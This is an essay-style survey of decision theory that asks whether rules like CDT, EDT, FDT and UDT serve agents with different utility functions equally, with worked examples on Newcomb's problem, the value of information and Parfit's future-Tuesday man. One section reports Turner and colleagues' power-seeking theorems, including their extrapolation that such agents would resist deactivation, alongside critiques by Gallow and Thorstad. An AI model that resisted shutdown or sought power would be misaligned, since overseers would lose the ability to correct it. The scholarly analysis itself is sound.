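# Decision theory and agents whose utility functions differ

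## What a decision theory takes as given, and three senses of neutrality

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A particular decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, wants and options and returns a choice. Philosophers have argued for half a century over which rule is best, but far less over the wants, which most of them leave to the agent. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes the usual aim as an account of how to take the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be".

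If the ends can be anything, what can a single theory offer agents whose ends differ? A generous person and a spiteful one who follow the same rule might get the same advice or opposite advice. The rule might work well for both, or it might always work well for one and regularly work badly for the other.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent has a preference when it would rather have one outcome than another. A utility function represents a set of these preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

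Thoma's example is a choice between a year sailing the Caribbean and a year at home. The sailor thinks her boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. For her, a year sailing has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it leaks, while a year at home has utility 100 either way. Sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should sail. We can add a neighbour who has the same beliefs about the boat but enjoys sailing less. He assigns utility 120 to a year on a seaworthy boat, and his other utilities match hers. His expected utility from sailing is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 20 = 70, so he should stay at home. Neither of them is making a mistake, even though they share the same beliefs and choose differently.

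Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the history of these numbers back to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money. By that rule, an even chance of two dollars is worth as much as a sure dollar, yet it seems nobody should stake a last dollar on it when losing means going hungry. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the utility of money, and proposed the same utility function, the logarithm of wealth, for everybody. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern let the function differ from person to person. They proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, she has her own utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Ten years later Leonard Savage extended the result to people who aren't given probabilities, and derived both their beliefs and their utilities from their preferences.

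These theorems do not fully determine the utility function. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number and add any constant, the new function represents the same preferences. For example, if we divide the sailor's utilities by ten and subtract five, they become 15, −3 and 5. Sailing then scores 6 against 5 for staying home, so she still sails. Buchak concludes that the zero point is not a real fact about the agent. The same is true of the size of the unit. The ratios between differences in utility, however, stay the same. On either scale, the step up from home to a good voyage is 1.25 times the step down from home to a bad one. That ratio determines how likely it must be that the boat is sound before she should sail, which here is anything above four in nine.

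The same freedom blocks comparisons between people. Suppose a good voyage beats home by 100 on the sailor's scale and by 20 on her neighbour's. This does not show that she would gain five times as much as he would, because multiplying all his numbers by ten raises his gain to 200 without changing any of his choices. Nothing in either person's preferences ties the two scales together. One can tie them by assumption, for instance by ruling that the distance from worst to best outcome counts the same for everyone, but that extra claim needs a defence. Some philosophers hold that utility measures something real in the mind, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. The first group can believe that there is a fact about who wants the voyage more, but they cannot derive it from the theorems.

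Nothing so far requires utility to track money, pleasure or the agent's own interests. Savage meant the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, so if she cares about her rival's misery, the description includes it. But her preferences must be consistent. She may not prefer b to a, c to b and a to c, because no assignment of numbers could give the preferred outcome in each pair the higher utility. Thoma worries that this requirement may rule out nothing, since any such cycle disappears if outcomes are described finely enough (for example, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c"). John Broome's remedy is to add that reason requires indifference between some outcomes. Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays raises the question of how far reason can constrain preferences in this way.

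### One sum, four theories

The best-known rival theories share a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · u(o)

where a is an act, x is whatever the agent has observed so far, the sum runs over possible outcomes o, and u is the utility function. The awkward term is P(a ↪ o; x). It stands for the probability that o comes about on the hypothesis that the agent does a, and the theories disagree about how to build that hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a remark from the philosopher James Joyce: decision theories do not compete over value, they differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

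Filling in the term in different ways gives the main contenders:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) maximises Σ P(o | do(a), x) · u(o).
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises Σ P(o | a, x) · u(o).
- Functional decision theory (FDT) maximises Σ P(o | do(A(x) = a)) · u(o), where A is the function that the agent's decision procedure computes.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT) maximises Σ P(o | π) · u(o), where π is a policy, meaning a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.

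EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it does a, and updates all its beliefs accordingly. The "do" in CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(a), the agent sets its act to a, recalculates whatever the act causes, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. An act can be evidence about the past, but do(a) never changes the past, so CDT ignores such evidence.

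FDT keeps Pearl's surgery but applies it to a different variable, the output of the function that the agent computes. When the agent imagines a different output, anything else that computes the same function, such as an exact copy or a predictor's accurate model of the agent, changes along with it. Soares and Levinstein (2017) set out EDT, CDT and FDT as sums of this kind in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but they admit that nobody yet has a full theory of what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output other than its actual one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) go further in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, arguing that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn these probabilities from observation and experiment. In the standard puzzles, though, the answers are clear enough to work with.

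*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) introduced UDT as an algorithm that is given a utility function and a list of programs that might describe the world. When it receives an input, it returns the output with the best expected results, without first revising its probabilities in light of that input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formally states both this version and Dai's later improvement, which is the version listed above. Before receiving any input, the improved algorithm scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and chooses the best one. It then returns the output that this mapping assigns to the input it receives.

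FDT and UDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but they write FDT in terms of acts for simplicity. MacDermott and colleagues treat "updateless" as a feature that can be added to any of the other kinds of theory, which gives them six theories, including an updateless CDT. For the question of differing values, the important point is that u is a multiplier in all of these formulas, and the theories differ over the factor it multiplies.

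CDT, EDT and FDT usually agree. They do so whenever everything correlated with an agent's act is correlated because the act causes it. CDT disagrees with the other two in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Let utility equal dollars. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. If it takes both, the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its act cannot change the probability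 p that the million is there. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one whatever p is, so it takes both. An FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns a different answer and that the predictor's model of that function changes to match. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so it takes one box. A UDT agent has nothing to observe before it chooses, so its policy is a single act, and it takes one box on the same figures.

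### A rule, a policy and an act

The claim that a decision theory treats everyone alike can mean that everyone follows the same rule, adopts the same policy, or performs the same act. Counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, shows how these differ. An agent starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

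Suppose the coin has landed heads. An agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps its money, since paying can now only cost it $100. A UDT agent evaluates the policy as it looked before the toss. If the predictor makes no mistakes, an agent with the policy of paying ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent with the policy of refusing ends with $100 either way. So a UDT agent that values each dollar equally pays. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that choosing a policy and choosing an act based on one's observations often give the same result. Where they differ, an agent that chooses policies can always copy one that chooses acts, but not vice versa.

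A second UDT agent differs from the first only in what it wants. It needs exactly $100 for a ticket home and has no use for more, so any balance of $100 or above has utility 100, and a balance of $0 has utility 0. The policy of paying gives it 0 on heads and 100 on tails, an average of 50, while refusing gives it 100 for certain, so it refuses. Although the two agents share a decision rule and a set of beliefs, they adopt different policies, each correct under UDT, and so act differently when the coin lands heads.

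Agents with different decision theories can also make the same choice. EDT and FDT agents both leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons, so we can learn little about an agent's decision theory from a single choice.

### Three senses of neutrality

A theory is neutral in what it accepts if it can be applied to any coherent utility function. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT are all neutral in this sense more or less by construction, because each takes a utility function as an input and works with any coherent one. McAllister's specification of UDT lists a utility function among the parts that somebody has to supply. Soares and Levinstein also take the agent's utilities as given. Anyone who thinks that some ends are irrational in themselves will regard this as a gap, and Thoma grants that for such a person expected utility theory can be at best part of an account of rationality.

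Neutrality in what a theory recommends is much more demanding, because it requires the same act or policy for agents with different utility functions. A bad theory can still meet this requirement easily. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It gives kind and cruel agents the same useless advice.

A theory is neutral in whom it serves if it helps agents reach their own ends equally well, whatever those ends are. This is the hardest of the three senses to define precisely. Different agents' utility scales have no common unit, so "equally well" cannot mean that two agents finish with the same utility. We can instead test whether each agent, judged by its own utility function, would have done better by following a rival theory.

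Even that test is disputed. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agents mostly get $1,000 and the others mostly get a million. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT. Buchak reports the usual reply that people who take one box are being rewarded for irrationality. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares, defends that reply for a version of the problem with two transparent boxes. It argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who does it ends up poorer. Both sides agree about who gets rich but disagree about whether getting rich is the test of a rational choice. Whom a theory serves is a factual question, and we can settle it without deciding who was rational.

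Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best on every problem, since a mind reader can always decide to pay only agents who follow EDT. They restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the result depends only on what the agent does, and they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Comparing agents with different values requires a similar restriction. If a mind reader fines people for being spiteful, spiteful people end up poorer under every decision theory, but this is not evidence that any of those theories is biased against them.

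Each case below tests one or more of these kinds of neutrality, but a short proof limits what the cases can show about the second kind.

### Why agents with opposite wants get opposite advice

Take any theory that scores each option a by the sum

V(a) = Σ q(o, a) · u(o)

where q(o, a) is the probability that the theory attaches to outcome o when the agent considers a. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all have this form (for UDT the options are policies). Now take a second agent with the same beliefs and the same options, whose utility function is −u. It wants most what the first agent wants least. Its score for a is

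Σ q(o, a) · (−u(o)) = −V(a).

Every score changes sign, so the ranking reverses. If a is the single best option for the first agent, it is the single worst for the second, so the theory cannot strictly recommend the same option to both. Even when options tie for first place, no option ranks first for both agents unless all the options score the same, in which case neither agent has any reason to choose one over another. In the boat example, an agent whose utilities are the negative of the sailor's has −200, −20 and −100. Sailing scores −110 and staying home scores −100, so this agent stays home.

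The proof holds whether the theory uses causal, evidential or logical probabilities, but it requires the score to be a plain weighted sum of utilities. It therefore doesn't apply to maximin, a rule under which an agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The sailor's worst result at sea is 20, against 100 at home, so under maximin she stays home. For the agent with the opposite utilities, the worst result at sea is −200, against −100 at home, so it stays home too.

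Positive rescaling, by contrast, leaves the recommendation unchanged. If v = cu + d, with c greater than zero, the score of every option becomes cV(a) + d, because the probabilities add up to one, and the order of the options stays the same. Agents whose utilities differ only in this way always get the same advice, as they should, since they have the same preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, if two agents rank every lottery alike, their utilities can differ only by such a rescaling, so agents who want different things must disagree about some choice. They can still agree about many others. For example, someone who puts a good voyage at 190 and otherwise matches the sailor scores the trip at 105, and also sails. A theory of expected utility maximisation can therefore be neutral in what it recommends only over a limited range of problems or a limited family of utility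 functions, and the interesting question is how wide those limits are.

Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Suppose an agent wants as little money as possible but must take either the opaque box or both boxes. If it follows CDT, it takes only the opaque box, to avoid the guaranteed $1,000 in the other one. The predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box, so the agent almost always leaves with a million dollars. If it follows EDT, FDT or UDT, it takes both boxes and its expected winnings are only $11,000. Every theory has reversed its advice, as the proof requires. By the self-comparison test, though, CDT serves the money-hater exactly as badly as it serves the money-lover. Reversing an agent's utilities reverses what a theory recommends but doesn't change how well the theory serves the agent.

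The proof holds beliefs fixed, but changing an agent's utilities can also change what it should believe. If agents know that they follow CDT, a money-lover should expect the opaque box to be empty and a money-hater should expect it to be full. This difference is harmless here, because CDT's verdict for each agent doesn't depend on the chance that the box is full. In other problems, an agent's wants are evidence about its situation or about what other agents will do, so changing u also changes q. Under FDT, the answer can also depend on whether an agent's utilities count as part of the algorithm it is running.

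## Bets and information that suit every utility function of a kind

When the odds of each option are fixed, agents with opposite preferences can't share a single best option, but agents whose preferences have something in common often can. Economists have worked out exactly how much those preferences must have in common for one ranking of bets to suit all the agents.

### Bets that everyone who wants more money ranks alike

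Suppose a fair coin settles two bets. One pays $10 or $20, and the other pays $5 or $20. The expected utility of the 10-or-20 bet exceeds that of the 5-or-20 bet by

0.5 × [u(10) − u(5)]

because the $20 terms cancel. This is positive for anyone who would rather have $10 than $5, however rich or cautious they are.

The general relation is first-order stochastic dominance. Bet F dominates bet G if, for every amount x, F gives at least as high a probability of winning x or more, and for some x a higher one. Both bets above give an even chance of $20, but only the 10-or-20 bet guarantees at least $10. Every agent who wants more money prefers a dominating bet. A bet's expected utility is the utility of the smallest prize in either bet, plus the gain in utility from each prize to the next, multiplied by the probability of winning at least the larger prize. Each gain is positive for such an agent,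 and F is at least as likely as G to reach each prize and more likely to reach some, so F has higher expected utility. The converse also holds, because if G is more likely than F to reach some amount x, then an agent who cares about almost nothing except reaching x will prefer G.

Now compare the 10-or-20 bet with $15 for certain. The certain sum is better by

0.5 × {[u(15) − u(10)] − [u(20) − u(15)]}

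so the choice depends on whether the step from $10 to $15 is worth more than the step from $15 to $20. For a risk-averse agent, which in expected utility theory means one who gains less from each extra dollar than from the one before, it is. If utility is the square root of the prize, $15 scores 3.87 and the bet scores 3.82. An agent who values every dollar equally is indifferent. An agent who needs $20 for a ticket should take the bet.

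Second-order stochastic dominance covers this case. A bet's average shortfall is the average amount by which its prize falls below a given target, counted as zero when the prize meets the target. F second-order dominates G if its average shortfall is no larger for any target and smaller for at least one. With a target of $15, the certain sum never falls short, while the bet falls short by $2.50 on average. With a target of $20 or more, the average shortfalls are equal. Every risk-averse agent who wants more money therefore prefers the certain sum. If the certain sum is $12 instead, risk-averse agents disagree. The agent with square-root utility takes the bet, while someone with hardly any use for money beyond $12 takes the $12.

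An agent who wants less money belongs to neither group and prefers the 5-or-20 bet to the 10-or-20 bet. The same may be true of a spiteful agent. Suppose his rival receives two dollars for every dollar he wins, and he dislikes each of the rival's dollars as much as he likes one of his own. Each dollar he wins then leaves him worse off, so he also prefers the 5-or-20 bet. If the rival gets nothing, he prefers the 10-or-20 bet, as agents who want more money do.

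The class can also depend on the decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent thinks that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so taking both first-order dominates, and every CDT agent who wants more money takes both. For an EDT or FDT agent facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box gives a 1% chance of nothing, while taking both guarantees at least $1,000. Neither option dominates. An EDT agent who urgently needs $1,000 and has little use for more should take both boxes, although most EDT agents should take one. CDT therefore recommends the same choice to a wider family of agents here, even though that choice leaves most of them poorer.

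Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory changes the class in another way. As Buchak notes in her survey, most people would take a sure $100 over an even chance of $50 or $150, and they don't seem irrational for it. Bernoulli's explanation is that extra money adds less and less utility. Risk-weighted theory allows a second explanation, which is that the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If a bet yields x, or with probability p something better, y, its value is

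u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². If this agent values every dollar equally, an even chance of $50 or $150 is worth 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 75, so it takes the sure $100.

Because r rises with p, this agent still respects first-order dominance, and values the 10-or-20 bet at 12.5 and the 5-or-20 bet at 8.75. It also prefers a certain $15 to the 10-or-20 bet, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would be indifferent. A money-hater with the same r and reversed utilities values the certain $15 at −15 and the bet at −20 + 0.25 × 10 = −17.5, so it takes the certain $15 too. The proof that opposite utilities lead to opposite recommendations does not apply here, because the risk-weighted value is not a plain weighted sum of utilities.

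### Free information

Even under ordinary expected utility theory, agents with opposite preferences can agree about whether to gather information before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility, whatever the utility function.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the value of free information with a $1 bet at even odds on a horse, Red Rum. Suppose he has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast, which is equally likely to be a win or a loss. Red Rum's chance rises to 80% if she predicts a win and falls to 20% if she predicts a loss. An agent who listens bets only after a favourable forecast, when the bet is worth 60 cents on average. This happens half the time, so the expected gain from listening is 30 cents.

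For the general proof, let K stand for the possible states of the world, e for the possible results of looking, and u(a, K) for the utility of act a in state K. The two values are

- choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ Σ_K P(K and e) · u(a, K)
- looking first: Σₑ maxₐ Σ_K P(K and e) · u(a, K)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. An agent who chooses now must pick a single act for all results, while an agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result, even if that is the same act every time. So looking first can't have a lower expected utility, and it has a higher one if some possible result would lead the agent to a strictly better act than the one it would choose now. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation, where a government that can fit a tax regime to each state will do at least as well by its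 own standard as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

The proof assumes nothing about u, so it also applies to someone who wants to lose money. He listens to the tipster and bets on Red Rum only after an unfavourable forecast. This is consistent with the reversal proof, which holds fixed the probability of each outcome under each option, whereas listening leads to different outcomes for different listeners because they use the forecast differently. Both agents' best policies begin with listening, but their full policies are still opposed, since "listen, and bet after a favourable forecast" is the best policy for the money-lover and the worst for the money-hater.

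Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Savage proved a version in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

Information is free in this sense only if getting it involves nothing the agent would rather avoid. A racing fan who enjoys suspense may rationally refuse the tip. Getting the information also mustn't disturb what matters to the agent. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, proves that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. If the bookmaker turns away anyone who has heard the forecast, an agent who hears it may miss a good bet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*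 (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where an agent's acts may alter the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about.

Good's theorem compares some information with none, while David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, compares two sources of information. Source A is at least as valuable as source B to every expected utility maximiser, whatever their beliefs, utilities and available acts, if and only if one could reproduce B's reports by adding random errors to A's, with error rates that don't depend on the true state. Suppose tipster A is right 90% of the time whichever way the race goes. If a messenger reverses a random quarter of her forecasts, they are right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. So nobody should prefer a tipster who is right 70% of the time, whichever way the race goes, to tipster A. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment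 from One Quantity* (2026) describes the claim that new information has non-negative value as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem. It is one because ignoring a source is equivalent to having none.

For many pairs of sources, neither is better for every agent. In a three-horse race, one tipster might know only whether the grey will win and another only whether the bay will. Someone who can bet only on the grey wants the first tipster's help, and someone who can bet only on the bay wants the second's. Agents also differ in how much they gain from the same source. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) examines when every source is more valuable for one decision problem than for another. As its title suggests, this happens when someone adds a second decision to the original one, since the same information can then help with both.

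### Agents who should refuse to look

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands, because the proof relies on substantial assumptions. One is that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the agent's act. EDT drops this assumption, and Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show the consequence. The predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box, and she is just as accurate about people who accept. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, it will take both boxes, because its choice no longer tells it anything about the money. Before looking, it therefore treats accepting the offer as evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it should refuse the offer and even pay to avoid looking.

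An EDT agent who wants as little money as possible should also refuse to look. Without looking, it takes both boxes and expects $11,000. If it looked, it would leave the visible $1,000 behind, and the predictor would have foreseen this and filled the opaque box. Reversing what the agent wants doesn't change the refusal, so the refusal comes from the decision procedure.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of Sia, an agent who follows EDT and wants only paperclips. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave her 100 paperclips if he foresaw that she would hand one back today. Before deciding, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what he predicted. If she learns the prediction, she won't hand one back, so he will have given her nothing. If she stays ignorant, she will hand one back and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A "sophisticated" agent, who predicts her own later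 choices and plans around them, therefore gives up the 90. A "resolute" agent, who makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it, learns the prediction, hands back one paperclip anyway and finishes with 99. A UDT agent would finish with 99 for the same reason.

Risk-weighted agents can refuse information even when no predictor is involved. An agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would accept a bet that wins $60 with probability 0.8 and loses $40 otherwise, because it values the bet at −40 + 0.64 × 100 = 24. Suppose it can first run a free test. Half the time the test shows that the bet is certain to win, and half the time it lowers the chance of winning to 0.6. After the bad result the agent would turn the bet down, because the bet is then worth −40 + 0.36 × 100 = −4. Taking the test first therefore gives the agent an even chance of $60 or nothing, which it values at 0.25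 × 60 = 15. That is less than 24, so by its own standard the agent does better to skip the test. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would bet after either result, so the test would neither help nor harm it. The risk-weighted agent could also take the test safely if it could commit to betting whatever the result.

Ahmed and Salow describe a failure that doesn't depend on an unusual choice rule. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer who glances at it can narrow the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at 53, she can rule out all but 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. A glance misleads her in this way wherever the hand points. If a bet on odd or on even costs 60 cents and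 pays $1, she should buy neither before looking, but after looking she will always buy the losing one. The example assumes that she can't tell exactly what evidence she has, because otherwise she could work out the middle number. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like that, but Ahmed and Salow reply that advice which depends on the answer isn't a platitude.

Good's theorem also requires the agent to have precise beliefs and a precise utility function. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not hold for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

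### Keeping options open

An agent can also benefit from waiting if it will have more to choose from later. Suppose it can either accept one particular outcome now or choose its favourite of n other outcomes later. If we know nothing about its preferences, we might model its utilities for the n + 1 outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one is among the n later options is n/(n + 1), or 75% when n is three.

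An agent and its opposite can both prefer the menu, for the same reason that they can both want the racing tip. This happens whenever the single outcome is neither the best nor the worst of the set, which is half the time when the menu has three outcomes. But the 25% of agents that like the single outcome best should take it. The 75% figure helps an outsider guess what an unknown agent will do, but it doesn't help an agent that already knows what it wants. An option that is better by first-order dominance, however, is the right choice for every agent that wants more money.

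Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, develop this idea for agents that move through a finite set of states and collect rewards. They define "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose going left leads to tea, going right leads to a choice of coffee or juice, and the three drinks have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best drink is on the right. If tea has the highest reward, swapping its reward with coffee's makes going right the better choice, so every order that favours left has at least one matching order that favours right. They prove that the same matching works whenever one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers, and perhaps more, provided the routes meet certain conditions.

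Turner and colleagues' main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of states where it could stay. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings reachable, so for most reward functions it is best not to die immediately. Turner and colleagues extrapolate that agents of this kind would generally resist deactivation. They caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems would seek power, since the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many agents that do not choose optimally.

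Gallow is criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader claim that agents with a wide range of goals would pursue survival, resources and better technology. He draws the desirability Sia assigns to each possible world independently from symmetric distributions with the same average. For any two acts, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one as the other. This is compatible with the menu result, because a large group of plans can be likely to contain the best plan even if no single plan in it is more likely than not to be better than a given alternative.

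Gallow accepts that random desires favour choices that leave more options open, but denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play. Unlike in Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps most options open, Sia must risk death to reach most of hers.

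An agent with random desires is also more likely to favour acts with predictable results. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over all of them, so it is rarely extremely high. Plans with many later steps are often unpredictable, and Gallow says in a reply to a critic that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in the critic's example. An agent also doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would help it. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it.

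These results all depend on how one weights utility functions. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour each of them, so "most desire functions" has no meaning until someone assigns weights. Turner and colleagues give every reshuffling of a reward function equal weight, but acknowledge that some are more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good one. The assumption that an agent values each outcome independently is also questionable, because agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. If the three outcomes on a menu are nearly identical, the chance that the menu contains the best outcome falls from 75% towards 50%. Gallow agrees that his distribution over desires is the right target for objections, but he wants critics to say which distribution they would use instead.

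## The man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays

So far, every coherent utility function has counted as a legitimate input, even that of someone who wants to lose money. Philosophers who think some should not count often cite an imaginary man from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he gives no weight to pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

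The man isn't confused about anything. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. He also knows that his indifference won't last, because throughout every Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

### A coherent utility function for each day

Suppose the Tuesday operation would cause ten units of pain and the Wednesday operation two. On Monday, the man's utility is minus the pain he will feel on days other than Tuesday, so the Tuesday operation has utility 0 and the Wednesday operation −2. If the hospital offers to choose the day by tossing a fair coin, he values the offer at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1. He prefers this to a guaranteed Wednesday operation with a better anaesthetic, which would cause 1.5 units of pain.

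Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require that the man can compare any two lotteries, that his preferences don't run in a circle, that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. Anyone who ranks lotteries by averaging a fixed set of numbers meets all four. For example, adding a half chance of some third outcome to both lotteries halves the gap between their averages but leaves the same lottery ahead. The axioms don't restrict where the numbers come from, so he satisfies them on Monday.

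On Tuesday morning he has a different utility function. The operation now has utility −10 if it happens today and −2 if it happens tomorrow, so he wants to wait. This function is also coherent, and the only problem is that he switches from one to the other. His preference has reversed even though the operations and his beliefs about them have not changed. His values are indexical, meaning that they refer to his own position in time, and such values cause separate difficulties for UDT.

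Ordinary people also reverse their preferences as an event approaches. In an article on rationality and time, Parfit (1984) describes deciding that in five minutes he will rip a plaster off his leg, because a moment's agony seems better than easing it off hair by hair. When the time comes, he changes his mind.

### When the change costs him money

Suppose the man would pay up to a dollar to avoid each unit of pain he cares about, and his operation is booked for Wednesday. On Monday the hospital offers to move it to Tuesday for $1. He pays, since the move spares him two units of pain that he minds. On Tuesday morning the hospital offers to move it back for $7. He pays again, because he now minds pain on either day and the move spares him eight units. He ends up with the Wednesday operation he started with and $8 less.

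He can avoid this if he knows on Monday that the hospital will make the second offer and that he will accept it. Paying the $1 then leads to a score of −2 − 8 = −10, while declining leads to −2, so he declines, as a sophisticated agent would. If he instead gives the second offer a probability of p, paying the $1 has an expected score of −1 − 9p, so he pays only when p is below 1/9. The hospital can be sure of collecting both fees only if it knows what it will offer on Tuesday and he doesn't.

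The hospital also can't collect both fees if nobody can change a booking on the day. The man will then pay up to $2 for the Tuesday slot. By Monday's standard he gets what he paid for, although on Tuesday he will bitterly regret it. A resolute man, who sticks to Monday's plan, likewise pays once and goes through the agony. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* sets out Bermúdez's objections to both sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated agent plans around its future preferences even when those are the ones it ought to satisfy. It is hard to see what could motivate a resolute agent to defer to preferences it no longer has, especially here, where deferring means enduring ten units of pain.

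Whether someone can exploit a set of preferences is a poor guide to whether the preferences are bizarre. If the man didn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesday, his values would still be strange, but he would pay the $1 and then turn down the second offer, because he would have no wish to move. Some common attitudes do leave people open to exploitation. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* considers people who would rather have a pain behind them than ahead of them, and who will also pay to make the worst possible outcome less bad. A series of choices can guarantee such people more pain with no benefit.

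### Can a preference be irrational in itself?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a desire cannot be unreasonable in itself. In his example, a person who would rather see "the destruction of the whole world" than get a scratched finger does not offend against reason. Hume took reasoning to be concerned with truth and falsity, and a desire can't be false. If a desire rests on a false judgement, only the judgement is unreasonable. The Tuesday man makes no false judgement, so by Hume's standard his indifference is not unreasonable.

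Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and that a desire is irrational if it gives a person no reason to act. The man prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will fall on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason to prefer it. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) adds that the severity of the agony is a reason not to prefer it.

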